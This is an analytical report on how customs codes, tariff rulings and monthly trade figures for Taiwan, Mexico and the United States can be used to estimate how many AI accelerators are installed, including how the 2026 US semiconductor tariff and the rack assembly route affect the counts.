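# Customs and Trade Statistics as Evidence of How Many AI Accelerators Are Installed

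## What customs records capture and how an AI server reaches a data center

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the world's supply, and nearly every accelerator crosses at least one border before anyone uses it. Customs offices record these crossings, and national statistical agencies publish the monthly totals.

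Analysts try to estimate how many accelerators a country has from the dollar value of its server imports. *Tariff Armageddon?*, a study by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts US imports of data processing machines and related equipment at $127 billion in 2024, 73 percent more than the year before. But that total also covers ordinary servers, docking stations, memory modules and power supplies, and some of the accelerators it includes may since have left the country. Converting the dollar value to a count requires some knowledge of what importers declare and the form in which accelerators are shipped.

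### What an importer declares

In the United States, an importer or its customs broker files an entry summary with U.S. Customs and Border Protection. According to the agency's *CBP Form 7501 Instructions* (2012), the summary identifies the importer, the recipient, the party that invoiced the goods, the carrier, the port they came through, and the dates they left the exporting country and arrived. It also lists the goods line by line. The federal regulation *Completion of entry and entry summary documentation* (eCFR) requires separate statistical information for each class of goods that has its own reporting number, so a consignment of servers and spare parts will usually produce several lines.

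The reporting number is based on the Harmonized System (HS), a product list that the World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains. According to the WCO's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*, the list has more than 5,000 commodity groups, each with a six-digit code, and more than 200 countries and economies use it. Code 8471.50 covers computer processing units, including servers, in all of them. Countries can then add their own digits. The ten-digit number 8471.50.0150 is a subdivision in the US tariff schedule, and another country may divide the same six-digit group differently or leave it whole. International comparisons therefore have to stop at six digits, where most AI hardware falls under three codes for servers, other computer units and computer parts. The codes also change from time to time. The next edition takes effect at the start of 2028, according to the WCO's *Amendments effective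 from 1 January 2028*, and any change to the computer headings would break a data series that spans that date.

Each line also gives a value. In US statistics this is the customs value, which the U.S. Census Bureau's *Guide to the U.S. International Trade Statistical Program* defines as, in general, the price the buyer paid or will pay, without freight, insurance or import duties. Many other countries include freight and insurance, as international guidelines recommend, so the same server can have a slightly higher value at one border than at another. The Census Bureau publishes US import values both with and without freight and insurance.

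U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Entry Summary (Form 7501)* (2025) has a column for net quantity, in the units that the tariff schedule prescribes. Where the unit is the number of items, a cabinet with 72 GPUs and a small office server each count as one. The form has no field for the number of processors inside a machine. One could be added, since importers of certain steel products must already report the country where the steel was melted and poured.

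Weight would help to tell a cabinet from an office server, but the U.S. Census Bureau has shipping weights only for goods that arrive by sea or air, not for servers trucked in from Mexico. The bureau may also withhold quantity or weight where the figures would reveal a single company's shipments, which is a real possibility in a trade with few large importers.

The filer is responsible for all of this information. Officials reject a form that omits required statistics or gives plainly wrong ones, but they do not penalize mistakes made in good faith. The resulting figures cover every document filed, so they have no sampling error, but they still contain mistakes. The Census Bureau lists missing or invalid product codes and wrong quantities among the most common. Such errors barely change the national trade balance but can matter a good deal in the detailed product lines that an estimate of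 accelerators has to use.

### Which arrivals count

The Census Bureau assigns an import to the month in which customs officers release the goods to the importer. It initially counts late records in a later month, then moves them to the correct one in its annual June revision, which covers the prior three years. Late records may therefore account for part of a sudden jump in the newest month.

The US publishes two import series. *General imports* measure everything that physically arrives from abroad, including goods that go straight into a bonded warehouse or foreign trade zone, where an importer can hold or process them before paying duty. *Imports for consumption* measure goods that have cleared customs, either on arrival or when they leave the warehouse or zone. If a server maker keeps boards in a trade zone for two months, the boards appear in general imports two months before they,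 or the servers that now contain them, appear in imports for consumption. General imports are the better guide to what has physically arrived, and adding the two series together would count the same goods twice.

Other countries use different rules for what counts as an import. UN Comtrade, the United Nations trade database, distinguishes between a general trade system, which includes free zones and customs warehouses, and a special trade system, which in its strict form records only goods that enter the part of the country where they can circulate without customs restriction. Under that strict rule, servers for a data center inside a free zone could run for years without being recorded as imports.

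Some accelerators enter a country and then leave it again. Goods that pass through the United States under bond, on their way from one foreign country to another, are *in transit* and are left out of the trade totals. But many companies file an ordinary import entry for such goods, then an export declaration when the goods leave. Those goods are counted first as imports and then as *re-exports*, which are foreign goods that leave in substantially the same condition as they arrived.

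US export controls could create such a case. NVIDIA's *Business*, a chapter of the company's annual report for fiscal 2026, describes a February 2026 license to send small amounts of its H200 accelerator to specific customers in China. The license requires the chips to be inspected in the United States first, and they incur a 25 percent tariff when imported for that inspection. Nvidia had earned nothing under the license when it filed the report. Any chips that took this route should appear in US imports without ever running in an American data center.

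The declaration also names two countries. The *country of origin* is where the goods were made or, if several countries were involved, where they last underwent a "substantial transformation" into a different article. The *exporting country*, or country of shipment, is the last country where the goods were part of commerce before being shipped to the United States. Published import figures normally classify goods by country of origin. Export figures use the last destination known to the exporter at the time, but the goods may end up elsewhere.

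### From packaged chip to rack

These definitions matter because an accelerator rarely travels from the chip factory to the data center fully assembled or in a single trip. Nvidia, the largest vendor, outsources its manufacturing. Foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC make the silicon wafers, and a packaging process called CoWoS joins the finished processor to its memory. The result is a packaged GPU, which cannot yet work by itself.

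Patel and colleagues traced the next steps as they stood in April 2025. TSMC ships the packages to Foxconn and Wistron, two Taiwanese companies with board plants in Taiwan and Mexico. The plants mount the GPUs on boards. For one product family this is a baseboard that carries several accelerators; for the GB200 generation it is a board that also holds a CPU. Foxconn and Wistron then sell the boards back to Nvidia, which sells them to contract manufacturers, the companies that assemble servers for other firms. These include Quanta, Wiwynn, Supermicro, and Foxconn and Wistron themselves, so Foxconn can sell a board to Nvidia and then buy it back. The contract manufacturer builds the boards into servers or trays, fits these into racks, and ships the racks to the customer.

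The sale back to Nvidia shows how much trade statistics can differ from company accounts. Customs offices record goods when they cross a border, regardless of who owns them. If Wistron sells a board in Taiwan to Nvidia, a California company, and Nvidia resells it to a nearby manufacturer, neither sale appears in customs records because the board has not left Taiwan. Changes of ownership do affect the declared value, though. A packaged GPU shipped to Mexico for mounting has not yet been resold by Nvidia, and its declared value may be well below that of the same GPU on a finished board a few weeks later.

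A U.S. Customs and Border Protection decision, *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), describes the last stages in more detail. It answers a query on behalf of Pegatron, another Taiwanese manufacturer, about the GB300 NVL72, a rack-scale system, which is a whole cabinet sold as one machine. Its computing parts are 18 compute trays, slide-in units with two CPUs and four GPUs each. The trays arrive in Mexico from Taiwan complete. Workers there put them into the rack, fill the cooling system, add the power module and network switch, run the cables and test the machine. The finished rack then goes to the United States with 72 GPUs inside.

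By the time the rack reaches the data center, its 72 GPUs have been imported twice under code 8471.50, first into Mexico as trays and then into the United States as a rack. Anyone who adds the two countries' imports together counts the GPUs twice.

The agency also ruled that the work in Mexico does not substantially transform the trays, so the rack's country of origin for special tariffs is still Taiwan, even though the exporting country is Mexico. If importers report origin to the statisticians on the same basis, US figures will list these racks as imports from Taiwan. It is hard to tell how consistently importers do this. Patel and colleagues found in Census Bureau data that Mexico still supplied about two thirds of US server imports in 2024, so many servers from Mexican plants evidently enter as Mexican goods. Most of those may be ordinary servers, and some may contain boards also made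 in Mexico.

Between the foundry and the data center, then, a GPU can cross a border in any of four forms.

| Form at the border | Coming from | Going to | Accelerators per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged GPU | TSMC in Taiwan | Board plant in Mexico | 1 |
| Board | Board plant in Taiwan or Mexico | Server or rack plant in Taiwan, Mexico or the United States | Several |
| Compute tray | Taiwan | Rack plant in Mexico | 4 in a GB300 system |
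| Complete rack | Rack plant in Taiwan, Mexico or the United States | Data center in any country | 72 in a GB300 NVL72 |

Few GPUs make all four crossings. A GPU that is assembled into a board, tray and rack in Taiwan and then flown to Virginia crosses one border, as part of a rack. A GPU that enters the United States on a board and goes into a rack built in Texas also crosses once, but it won't appear in a record of finished servers.

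Other vendors use other routes. Amazon had boards for its Trainium 2 chip assembled in Taiwan and racks in Mexico, while some AMD systems went through Malaysia. Routes also change over time. Nvidia reports that its supply chain is still mainly in Asia but is expanding into the United States and Latin America. Its next generation of systems, Vera Rubin, is already in full production, according to NVIDIA (2026). A rule of thumb fitted to 2025 racks will therefore need checking against the systems now crossing borders.

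### From a monthly flow to machines in place

Trade statistics measure a *flow*, the goods that enter or leave a country during a month, whereas the opening question was about a *stock*, the accelerators in place and usable on a given date. A country that imports 10,000 accelerators a month for two years and then stops has a flow of zero and a stock of perhaps 240,000. If its imports only halved, its stock could keep growing. Estimating the stock from trade figures takes three conversions, and each requires assumptions that cannot be drawn from customs records.

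Analysts must convert the trade value in customs records into the value of AI hardware. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a Federal Reserve staff note, counted more than $272 billion of world trade under the three main codes in the first half of 2025. They warned that the codes include products unrelated to AI and may omit some AI products. The narrower US code for GPUs is a worse measure. Imports under it are far smaller than TSMC's output of Nvidia chips would imply, probably because most GPUs arrive inside other products.

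Analysts must then convert the customs value of AI hardware into a number of accelerators, usually by assuming a price. For example, using round prices for illustration, $1 billion of racks with 72 GPUs each is 250 racks and 18,000 GPUs at $4 million a rack. At $3 million, it is about 333 racks and 24,000 GPUs, a third more. The right price also depends on the form of the goods, since a rack's value includes CPUs, cooling and network equipment that a bare board does not have.

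The last step is to estimate how many of the machines that arrived are installed. A rack may wait months after clearing customs for a building or a power connection, and some racks will leave the country again. Customs records don't show when older accelerators fail or are taken out of service. The full calculation starts with the number of machines already in place when the series began, adds later arrivals, and subtracts such losses.

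## The product codes under which AI accelerators cross borders

Estimates of a country's AI hardware imports start with the product code on each line of the customs declaration. The Harmonized System has no code for AI accelerators. Importers must declare them under codes for computers, computer parts or integrated circuits, and the correct code depends on how complete the machine is when it reaches the border.

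### What the codes contain

Most AI hardware crosses borders under the three codes for computers and their parts. A fourth code, 8542.31, covers processors not yet mounted on a board.

| Code | Legal description | AI goods | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units, except those of complete computers (8471.41) or computer systems (8471.49) | Servers such as Nvidia's DGX, compute trays, GB300 NVL72 racks | Servers without accelerators, some motherboards for small computers |
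| 8471.80 | Other units of automatic data processing machines | Baseboards such as Nvidia's HGX | Docking stations, control and adapter units |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of the machines of heading 8471 | Accelerator boards without a CPU | Gaming graphics cards, memory modules |
| 8542.31 | Integrated circuits that are processors or controllers, with or without memory and other circuits | Packaged GPUs and other bare AI chips | Processors for phones and laptops, microcontrollers for cars and appliances |

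In the tariff, an "automatic data processing machine" is a computer. De Soyres and colleagues based their estimate of AI trade on the first three codes and illustrated each with an Nvidia product. They used the DGX, a complete server, for 8471.50 and the HGX baseboard, which goes inside such a server, for 8471.80. They illustrated 8473.30, the parts code, with a GeForce RTX graphics card, which most buyers use for games. If a gaming card is typical of that code, much of the trade under it may have nothing to do with data centers.

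The ten-digit US codes are not much better at separating AI goods from the rest. In *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China*, U.S. Customs and Border Protection placed a small computer motherboard under 8471.50.0150. The board has 32 gigabytes of memory and one AMD chip that combines a CPU with graphics circuits, and its uses include gaming, graphics and AI. A GB300 NVL72 rack, which has 72 GPUs, falls under the same code. US statistics therefore add the two products together, and the published total doesn't show how many of each arrived.

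### Why the number for GPU chips records so little

The narrow US code for GPUs is 8542.31.0040, a subdivision of 8542.31. Imports under this code fall far short of TSMC's output, and De Soyres and colleagues suggest that the missing GPUs arrive inside other products.

The layout of the tariff supports that explanation. Heading 8542 covers integrated circuits by themselves. Once a factory mounts a GPU on a board, customs classifies the product as a computer part or a computer unit, which moves it from the tariff's chapter on electrical equipment to the one on machinery.

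Supply routes can also keep GPUs out of the US import data for 8542.31.0040. A packaged GPU that TSMC sends to a board plant in Mexico would count as an integrated circuit in Mexico's import figures. It would enter the United States later, on a board or in a rack, and would not be counted under that code.

A rise in the total under this number would also be a poor guide to how many AI accelerators are being installed. A sudden increase could mean that a board plant had opened in the United States and was importing packages that used to arrive on finished boards, or that more gaming chips were being imported. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are not graphics processors, so they would not belong under this number even if they arrived not mounted on boards.

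Estimates of how many GPUs enter Mexican board plants, however, need to include 8542.31, because the GPUs arrive as integrated circuits, even though the code also covers ordinary processors.

### How officials and judges choose a code

The importer proposes a code, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection can accept or change it. Importers can ask for a ruling in advance if they want certainty, and can file a protest and then sue if they disagree with the result. Two decisions from early 2026 show how this works for GPUs.

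U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified the GB300 NVL72 rack in ruling N359764, of March 31, 2026. Pegatron's agent had asked about the rack's origin and whether it qualified under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), and the agency needed a code to answer. The agent suggested 8471.50.0150. The agency agreed, giving as its only reason that the rack met the terms of the heading, and did not discuss any alternative.

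The whole cabinet goes under one code, so the customs value of "processing units" includes its cooling system, power module and network switch.

The agency also classified the compute trays under 8471.50 when they enter Mexico. Because the trays and the finished rack share a code, assembly in Mexico did not change the product's classification, and the rack appeared to fail the usual test for North American origin. It still qualifies for USMCA treatment because the agreement has a separate list of goods that count as North American whenever they arrive from another member country, and that list includes digital processing units under 8471.50. For special tariffs, however, the rack's origin is Taiwan. A researcher who takes USMCA claims as a sign of Mexican-made servers would therefore include racks whose accelerators came from Taiwan in finished trays.

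The ruling applies only to this product and to the facts in Pegatron's letter, but other companies' racks of the same design would be hard to distinguish from this one.

The other decision concerned a board without a CPU. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (2026), Judge Lisa Wang of the U.S. Court of International Trade had to classify the Nvidia CMP 170HX, a board for mining cryptocurrency. It has eight gigabytes of memory and a GA100 graphics processor, the design Nvidia also used in its A100 AI accelerator. The board has no display output, and Nvidia disabled its graphics features.

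Atlas, a large cryptocurrency miner, imported four shipments of these boards from China in late 2021. They entered under 8473.30.1180, a US number for circuit boards that are computer parts, and incurred a 25 percent duty on Chinese goods. The government later restored some exemptions for boards under that number, and Atlas asked for a refund. Customs officials refused it but did not dispute the code. Once the case was in court, the government argued for the first time that the boards belonged under 8543.90.68, a residual category for parts of electrical machines that the tariff does not list more specifically elsewhere.

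Wang applied three tests. The boards had to be parts or accessories, the machines they went into had to be automatic data processing machines, and the boards had to be used "solely or principally" with such machines. The boards easily met the first test because they do nothing until connected to a machine with a CPU.

The parties mainly disputed the second test. Under the tariff, a data processing machine must be freely programmable and able to store a program and the data it needs, do arithmetic that the user specifies, and run a program that makes logical decisions without human help. The government argued that Atlas's servers ran custom software and could only mine cryptocurrency. But its own expert testified that Atlas could replace the operating system, and that a computer with the board attached could still run a spreadsheet. Wang concluded that the servers were data processing machines.

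The boards therefore met the third test, since they had no use apart from such a machine. They were computer parts under 8473.30.1180, and the residual category did not apply. Atlas still did not get its refund. Two of the exemptions it claimed required a graphics function, which Nvidia had removed, and Wang found that the boards did not qualify for the third exemption, which covered unfinished logic boards.

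If the government had won, boards with data center GPUs would have gone into a category that studies of AI trade do not normally include. The decision makes that classification less likely for accelerators, which also depend on a host CPU and usually go into servers that can run many kinds of software.

The correct code for an HGX baseboard is unclear. The baseboard has no CPU, so Wang's reasoning would make it a plausible computer part under 8473.30, yet de Soyres and colleagues list it under 8471.80 as a computer unit. Such ambiguity probably helps explain why the United States and Taiwan often record the same trade under different codes. Adding up the trade under all three codes removes most of the problem, because a baseboard counts once whichever code the importer picks.

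### Disagreement and misdeclaration

Atlas openly declared what it was importing, and the two sides disagreed about its legal classification. In a deliberate misdeclaration, by contrast, the importer knows the correct code, value or description but gives another, perhaps to avoid a duty or to hide goods that need an export license. Both problems put goods in the wrong place in the statistics, but they cause different errors.

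An honest importer normally chooses between codes that both plausibly fit the goods. These are usually neighboring computer codes, so an analyst can allow for the confusion by adding them up. Someone who wants to hide accelerators has good reason to use a code that nobody associates with them, or to declare a server full of GPUs as an ordinary one. The first method removes the goods from the three codes, and the second leaves them there at a value that may be far too low. Either way, the estimate of accelerators is too small, and an analyst can't tell from the totals by how much.

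The incentive to misdeclare depends on the rules in force. The ordinary US duty on goods under 8471.50 is zero, so an importer can't reduce it by choosing another code. Special tariffs and export controls can create an incentive, so increasing or tightening them can make trade figures less reliable at a time when more people want to use them.

Corrections can also come too late to change the published statistics. More than four years passed between Atlas's shipments and the judgment. The Census Bureau's annual revision covers the prior three years, so a ruling for the government would probably have left the 2021 figures unchanged.

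### The tariff of January 2026

A US tariff that took effect on January 15, 2026, came closer than any of these codes to identifying AI chips by what they can do. President Trump's Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), imposed a 25 percent duty on what it describes as a very narrow category of semiconductors.

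The tariff applies only to goods under 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. It does not cover a bare GPU classified under 8542.31, even though the measure is nominally about semiconductors. Its drafters evidently expected the targeted chips to arrive on boards or in servers.

To incur the duty, the goods must be or contain a chip that falls within one of two performance windows. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) sets out both. Each window has one range for *total processing performance* and another for memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data to and from its memory:

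- Processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second.
- Processing performance between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

The text of the annex, which GOMSA (2026), a Mexican logistics company, reproduced, gives the formula for processing performance:

processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

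MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as chipmakers usually do in their specifications. The bit length is how many bits the chip uses for each number.

According to Nvidia's specifications, the main version of the H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by eight gives roughly 15,800. The chip's memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it falls in the first window. AMD's MI325X performs about 2,615 trillion such operations per second, which gives about 20,900, and has a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so it falls in the second. The same calculation for three other accelerators, also using their makers' specifications, shows how narrow the windows are.

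| Accelerator | Processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within a window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | About 15,800 | 3,350 | No, bandwidth too low |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes, the first |
| AMD MI300X | About 20,900 | 5,300 | No, bandwidth too low |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes, the second |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No, both too high |

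This approach spares laptops but also misses the H100 and the newer, faster B200, although Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, described it as a precise way to target AI accelerators without catching laptops.

The reason is export policy. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) concludes that the windows and exemptions together suggest that the tariff is aimed at H200 and MI325X chips bound for China, which incur the duty when they enter the United States for inspection. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods that they later export, but the proclamation rules this out. The effect is close to a 25 percent charge on sales to China, which Trump had earlier said he wanted.

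For statistics, the paperwork is more interesting than the duty. Everyone who imports goods under the three codes must add a second reporting number to show how the tariff applies. There are nine:

| Reporting number | What the importer declares | Extra duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9903.79.01 | Within a window, with no exemption | 25 percent |
| 9903.79.02 | Under one of the three codes but outside both windows | None |
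| 9903.79.03 | For a US data center | None |
| 9903.79.04 | For repairs or replacement in the United States | None |
| 9903.79.05 | For research and development in the United States | None |
| 9903.79.06 | For use by a US startup | None |
| 9903.79.07 | For consumer electronics and similar uses outside data centers | None |
| 9903.79.08 | For civil industrial uses outside data centers | None |
| 9903.79.09 | For the US public sector | None |

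The data center exemption covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. The importer still reports the value of the goods under their ordinary code, so the customs agency should be able to total the imports under each of the three codes by reporting number.

Such a total for 9903.79.01 would give a rough idea of how many H200s and MI325Xs had entered the country only to leave again, and an analyst could subtract them from US imports. The value under 9903.79.03 would show how many of the same chips were going to large American data centers. But a GB300 rack falls outside both windows and should go under 9903.79.02, together with docking stations, gaming cards and ordinary servers. An analyst could therefore learn little from the new numbers about the accelerators that now make up most of the trade.

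Neither the proclamation nor U.S. Customs and Border Protection's guidance provides for publishing these totals, and there is no sign of a public series. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) used the total for all computer processing units in the first half of 2026, $143.2 billion, to show how little of the trade the tariff touched. The reliability of the declarations is also uncertain. White & Case noted that the instructions did not say how importers should prove an exempt use.

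The tariff may soon change. The proclamation required the commerce secretary to report on the market for data center chips by July 1, 2026, so that the president could decide whether to alter the duty. In late August, Stan found that the report was still unpublished. According to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*, the secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in early September that a broad semiconductor tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States. In October, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) described the data center exemption as still under review and cited press reports that the next tariff would cover servers. CCIA lobbies for technology companies and opposes the change, but its timetable agrees with the other sources.

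A new tariff on servers in general would give importers more reason to ship early, choose a different code or declare a lower value, which would affect the figures. But if the tariff kept an exemption for data centers, importers would have to declare which servers were going there. The government would then have a record of data center imports much closer to what is needed to estimate the number of accelerators, though it might not publish the record.

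### Broader definitions of AI trade

Published figures for "AI trade" differ widely because they cover different goods. The World Trade Organization (WTO) counts roughly 100 product lines, from raw silicon and chipmaking equipment to finished servers. De Soyres and colleagues report that, by this definition, AI-related goods made up about 15 percent of world merchandise trade in the first half of 2025 and accounted for nearly half of its growth. Goods under the three codes that de Soyres and colleagues use made up roughly 2 percent of world trade in 2025.

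In *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026), Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a large language model to sort the ten-digit codes in US trade data. By this measure, AI-related products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025. Imports of these products had grown 73 percent since 2023, compared with 3 percent for all other imports.

*Much more than microchips* (Horwich 2026), an article from the same bank, explains the procedure. The model used official industry descriptions to rate the relevance of 18,364 codes to AI as high, medium or low, and it rated 645 as high. These include electrical, cooling and telecommunications equipment, as well as refined copper cathodes, which manufacturers make into wire. Waugh also had the model explain each decision. Varying the instructions and using a coarser method without a language model both gave similar results.

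That is some reassurance that the list does not depend on the wording of one prompt, but it does not show how much of each product goes to AI. All imports under a listed code count, including copper cathodes that end up in houses and cars.

Waugh was studying how the AI boom affects the US trade balance, so it makes sense to include copper and cooling equipment, which data centers have to buy. But neither contains an accelerator, and the value of imported copper has no stable ratio to the number of GPUs eventually installed. A country can also buy transformers and chillers a year before its first servers, or for a building that never gets any.

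The WTO list also covers several stages of production, so the same accelerator can add to the total more than once. For example, chipmaking equipment enters Taiwan, a packaged GPU leaves Taiwan for Mexico, and a finished rack goes from Mexico to the United States. The WTO counts all three shipments as AI-related trade, but only the last puts a usable accelerator in an American data center.

The three codes are therefore the best starting point for a count of accelerators. They include nearly every form in which an accelerator enters the United States, but exclude laptops, which have their own code (8471.30), and most of the materials and equipment used to build data centers. They also exist in every country that uses the Harmonized System, whereas Waugh's list relies on American ten-digit codes.

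Code 8471.50 deserves the most weight for countries that mainly buy finished machines. The other two codes matter more for countries where local factories build servers from imported boards. If those factories also mount bare chips, analysts have to examine 8542.31 as well.

### Whether AI servers will get their own code

A separate statistical number for AI servers would remove much of this guesswork. In the United States, the decision would be made by the 484(f) Committee, whose members come from the U.S. International Trade Commission (USITC), the customs agency and the Census Bureau. According to USITC's *484(f) Committee*, the group can create, change or delete ten-digit statistical numbers and add notes on how to use them. It can also change the unit in which importers report quantity. It cannot change duty rates or move goods to a different legal category, so a line for AI servers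 would have to be a subdivision of 8471.50.

A new number normally requires about $1 million of trade a year and at least three importers or exporters in an average month, so that the figures do not reveal one company's business. Trade in AI servers would exceed the first minimum many thousands of times over. It would probably meet the second too, unless the definition was so narrow that it covered only one manufacturer's product.

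The harder requirement is a description that importers and customs officers can apply. The committee prefers descriptions based on physical characteristics. In USITC's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* (2026), for example, it separated round silicon wafers for chips from square or rectangular wafers for solar cells, mainly by shape. But nobody can tell which processors are inside a closed cabinet by looking at it. The word "AI" would not help much either. In 2025, U.S. Customs and Border Protection received a request about an "AI Box" that is an external graphics unit for a desktop or laptop, with games among its main uses.

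Importers must already declare under the January tariff whether a chip falls within certain performance limits, so a statistical number could use a minimum performance level instead of narrow ranges. The committee also accepts descriptions based on unit value. A number for processing units worth more than, say, $100,000 each would cover most AI racks without anyone having to inspect their contents, though it would also cover some other expensive machines.

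Nobody seems to have asked for either so far. The requests in USITC's *Fall 2025 484(f) Statistical Reporting Numbers Under Consideration* (2025) cover frozen wild blueberries, gold bars and transistors, but none mentions servers or GPUs. The closest is a proposal to change the units of quantity for certain parts in several chapters, including machinery and electrical equipment. The spring list, USITC's *Statistical Reporting Numbers Under Consideration* (2026), includes gas turbines and transformer components, both of which data centers use, but nothing on servers, GPUs or AI. Requests that arrived by July 15, 2026 could lead to new numbers in January 2027. The next opportunity is July 2027, for requests made by mid-March.

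An international code would be more valuable because it would make countries' figures comparable, but it seems likely to take longer. The next edition of the Harmonized System, due in 2028, adds 428 six-digit subheadings. The World Customs Organization's summary of the major changes describes new categories for vaccines, dietary supplements, medical equipment and plastic waste, but does not mention servers or AI. Any smaller change to the computer codes would appear in the WCO's *Correlation Tables HS 2022*, which match the new subheadings to the old ones.

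The review behind the 2028 edition of the Harmonized System ran from July 2019 to June 2025, so most of it took place before AI servers became a major item of trade. If the next edition follows the usual five-year interval, a worldwide code for AI servers could not take effect before about 2033.

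## Monthly trade totals for Taiwan, Mexico and the United States

AI servers have no customs code of their own, so analysts have to track the trade through broader categories. Taiwan, Mexico and the United States, the three countries on the main route, all publish monthly figures, but news reports often quote them without giving the code. For example, Mexico's server sales to the United States in the first half of 2026 were about $60 billion according to one source and $78 billion according to another.

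### Taiwan's exports

Taiwan's Ministry of Finance releases preliminary customs figures about nine days after each month ends. US figures take longer; those for December 2025 came out on February 19, 2026. Taiwan's export figures are therefore usually the earliest official sign of how much hardware is on its way.

The ministry's headline category for this trade is *information, communication and audio-visual products*, the ministry's own grouping rather than an HS code. According to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's August exports hit record high on AI-related demand* (2026), demand for servers, storage devices, switches and routers lifted the category in August 2026 even though laptop sales were weak. Huang (2026), in *台灣出口又噴了！9月衝上872億美元、年增逾6成 進出口、出超「三創高」*, also mentions graphics cards. The ministry's monthly figure for exports to the United States is even broader because it covers all goods.

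January and February are best added together, because the Lunar New Year shortens one or the other. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's February exports rise for 28th straight month, hit new high* (2026) reported that Taiwan's total exports fell from $65.8 billion in January 2026 to $49.8 billion in February, which the ministry attributed mainly to holidays. The May and June figures below are from Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's exports hit 2nd highest level in May on AI boom* (2026) and a July report by Focus Taiwan (2026). The figures for October, the latest month, are from Ho (2026), *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*.

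| Period in 2026 | Information and communication exports, all countries | Growth on a year earlier | Exports of all goods to the US | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | $48.2 billion | 81.5% | $37.0 billion | 83% |
| May | $34.8 billion | 75.2% | $22.9 billion | 47.9% |
| June | $33.9 billion | – | – | – |
| August | $33.1 billion | 41.8% | $23.7 billion | 20.7% |
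| September | $39.1 billion | 103% | $27.5 billion | 106.2% |
| October | $47.6 billion | 72.9% | $32.9 billion | 55.9% |

March was probably the record month for the category before October. The ministry ranked May and then September as the second highest month ever, so some month before May must have exceeded September's $39.1 billion. March had the largest total exports of the months before May.

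Year-on-year growth in exports to the United States jumped from 21 percent in August 2026 to 106 percent in September, but the monthly value rose by only about a sixth. September's growth was so high mainly because exports were weak a year earlier. The growth rates imply exports of about $19.6 billion in August 2025, $13.3 billion in September and $21.1 billion in October. For the three months together, growth was about 56 percent.

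Taiwan's trade administration also publishes exports by HS chapter, the first two digits of the code. Chapter 84, machinery, includes all three main computer codes, along with products such as machine tools and chipmaking equipment. Tom's Hardware reports in *US imports from Taiwan now exceed imports from China* that Taiwan's chapter 84 exports to the United States rose from $64.2 billion in 2024 to $145.8 billion in 2025. The chapter accounted for about 94 percent of the growth in all Taiwanese exports to the United States that year. Most of the chapter's increase probably came from computers and their parts, since no other products in it seem likely to have grown on that scale.

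Figures for servers alone are scarcer. The Rio Times reports that Taiwan exported $183.5 billion of computers to all countries in 2025, up 117 percent. Taipei Times (2026) reports exports of $18.2 billion for "computing products including servers" in early 2026, apparently for January and February together. That would average about $9 billion a month, well below the 2025 average of $15 billion for computers, yet the ministry described the figure as almost double that of a year earlier. The $18.2 billion may instead cover February alone, or a smaller group of products.

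Taiwan's exports to Mexico started from a much lower level. In February 2025, exports of all goods to Mexico rose 130 percent to $939 million, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Finance ministry statistics head Beatrice Tsai said the United States might long ago have become Taiwan's largest market if the figures had included goods bound for Mexico. In August 2026, exports to Mexico were more than three times those of a year earlier.

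Mexico imported $15.1 billion of computer servers from Taiwan in 2025 and $28.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mexican records cited in S&P Global's *Mexico's Server Boom Reshapes AI Data Center Supply Chains* (2026). The 2026 figure averages about $4.7 billion a month, five times the value of all Taiwan's exports to Mexico in February 2025.

### US imports by source

Published estimates put US imports under code 8471.50, which includes servers, at $37 billion in 2023 and $165 billion in 2025. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, puts US server imports in 2024 at $61.8 billion, between those two figures. Hsiao's total for processing units in the first half of 2026, $143.2 billion, is already close to the estimate for all of 2025.

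The split by country is less clear. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a policy brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), states that Taiwan exported $86 billion in servers to the United States in 2025 and Mexico exported $80 billion. Together they come to $166 billion, slightly more than the estimated total under 8471.50, even though that total should also include servers from Vietnam, the third-largest supplier, and other countries.

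The brief does not give a code for its country figures, but they probably cover the whole of heading 8471, which includes laptops, storage drives and other equipment as well as servers. Opportimes' *Imports of Chinese computers* (2026) reports US Commerce Department figures for a category whose description matches that heading. US imports in that category came to $251.0 billion in 2025, including $85.5 billion from Taiwan. Since 8471.50 is only part of the heading, servers from Taiwan must have been worth less than $86 billion by the same measure.

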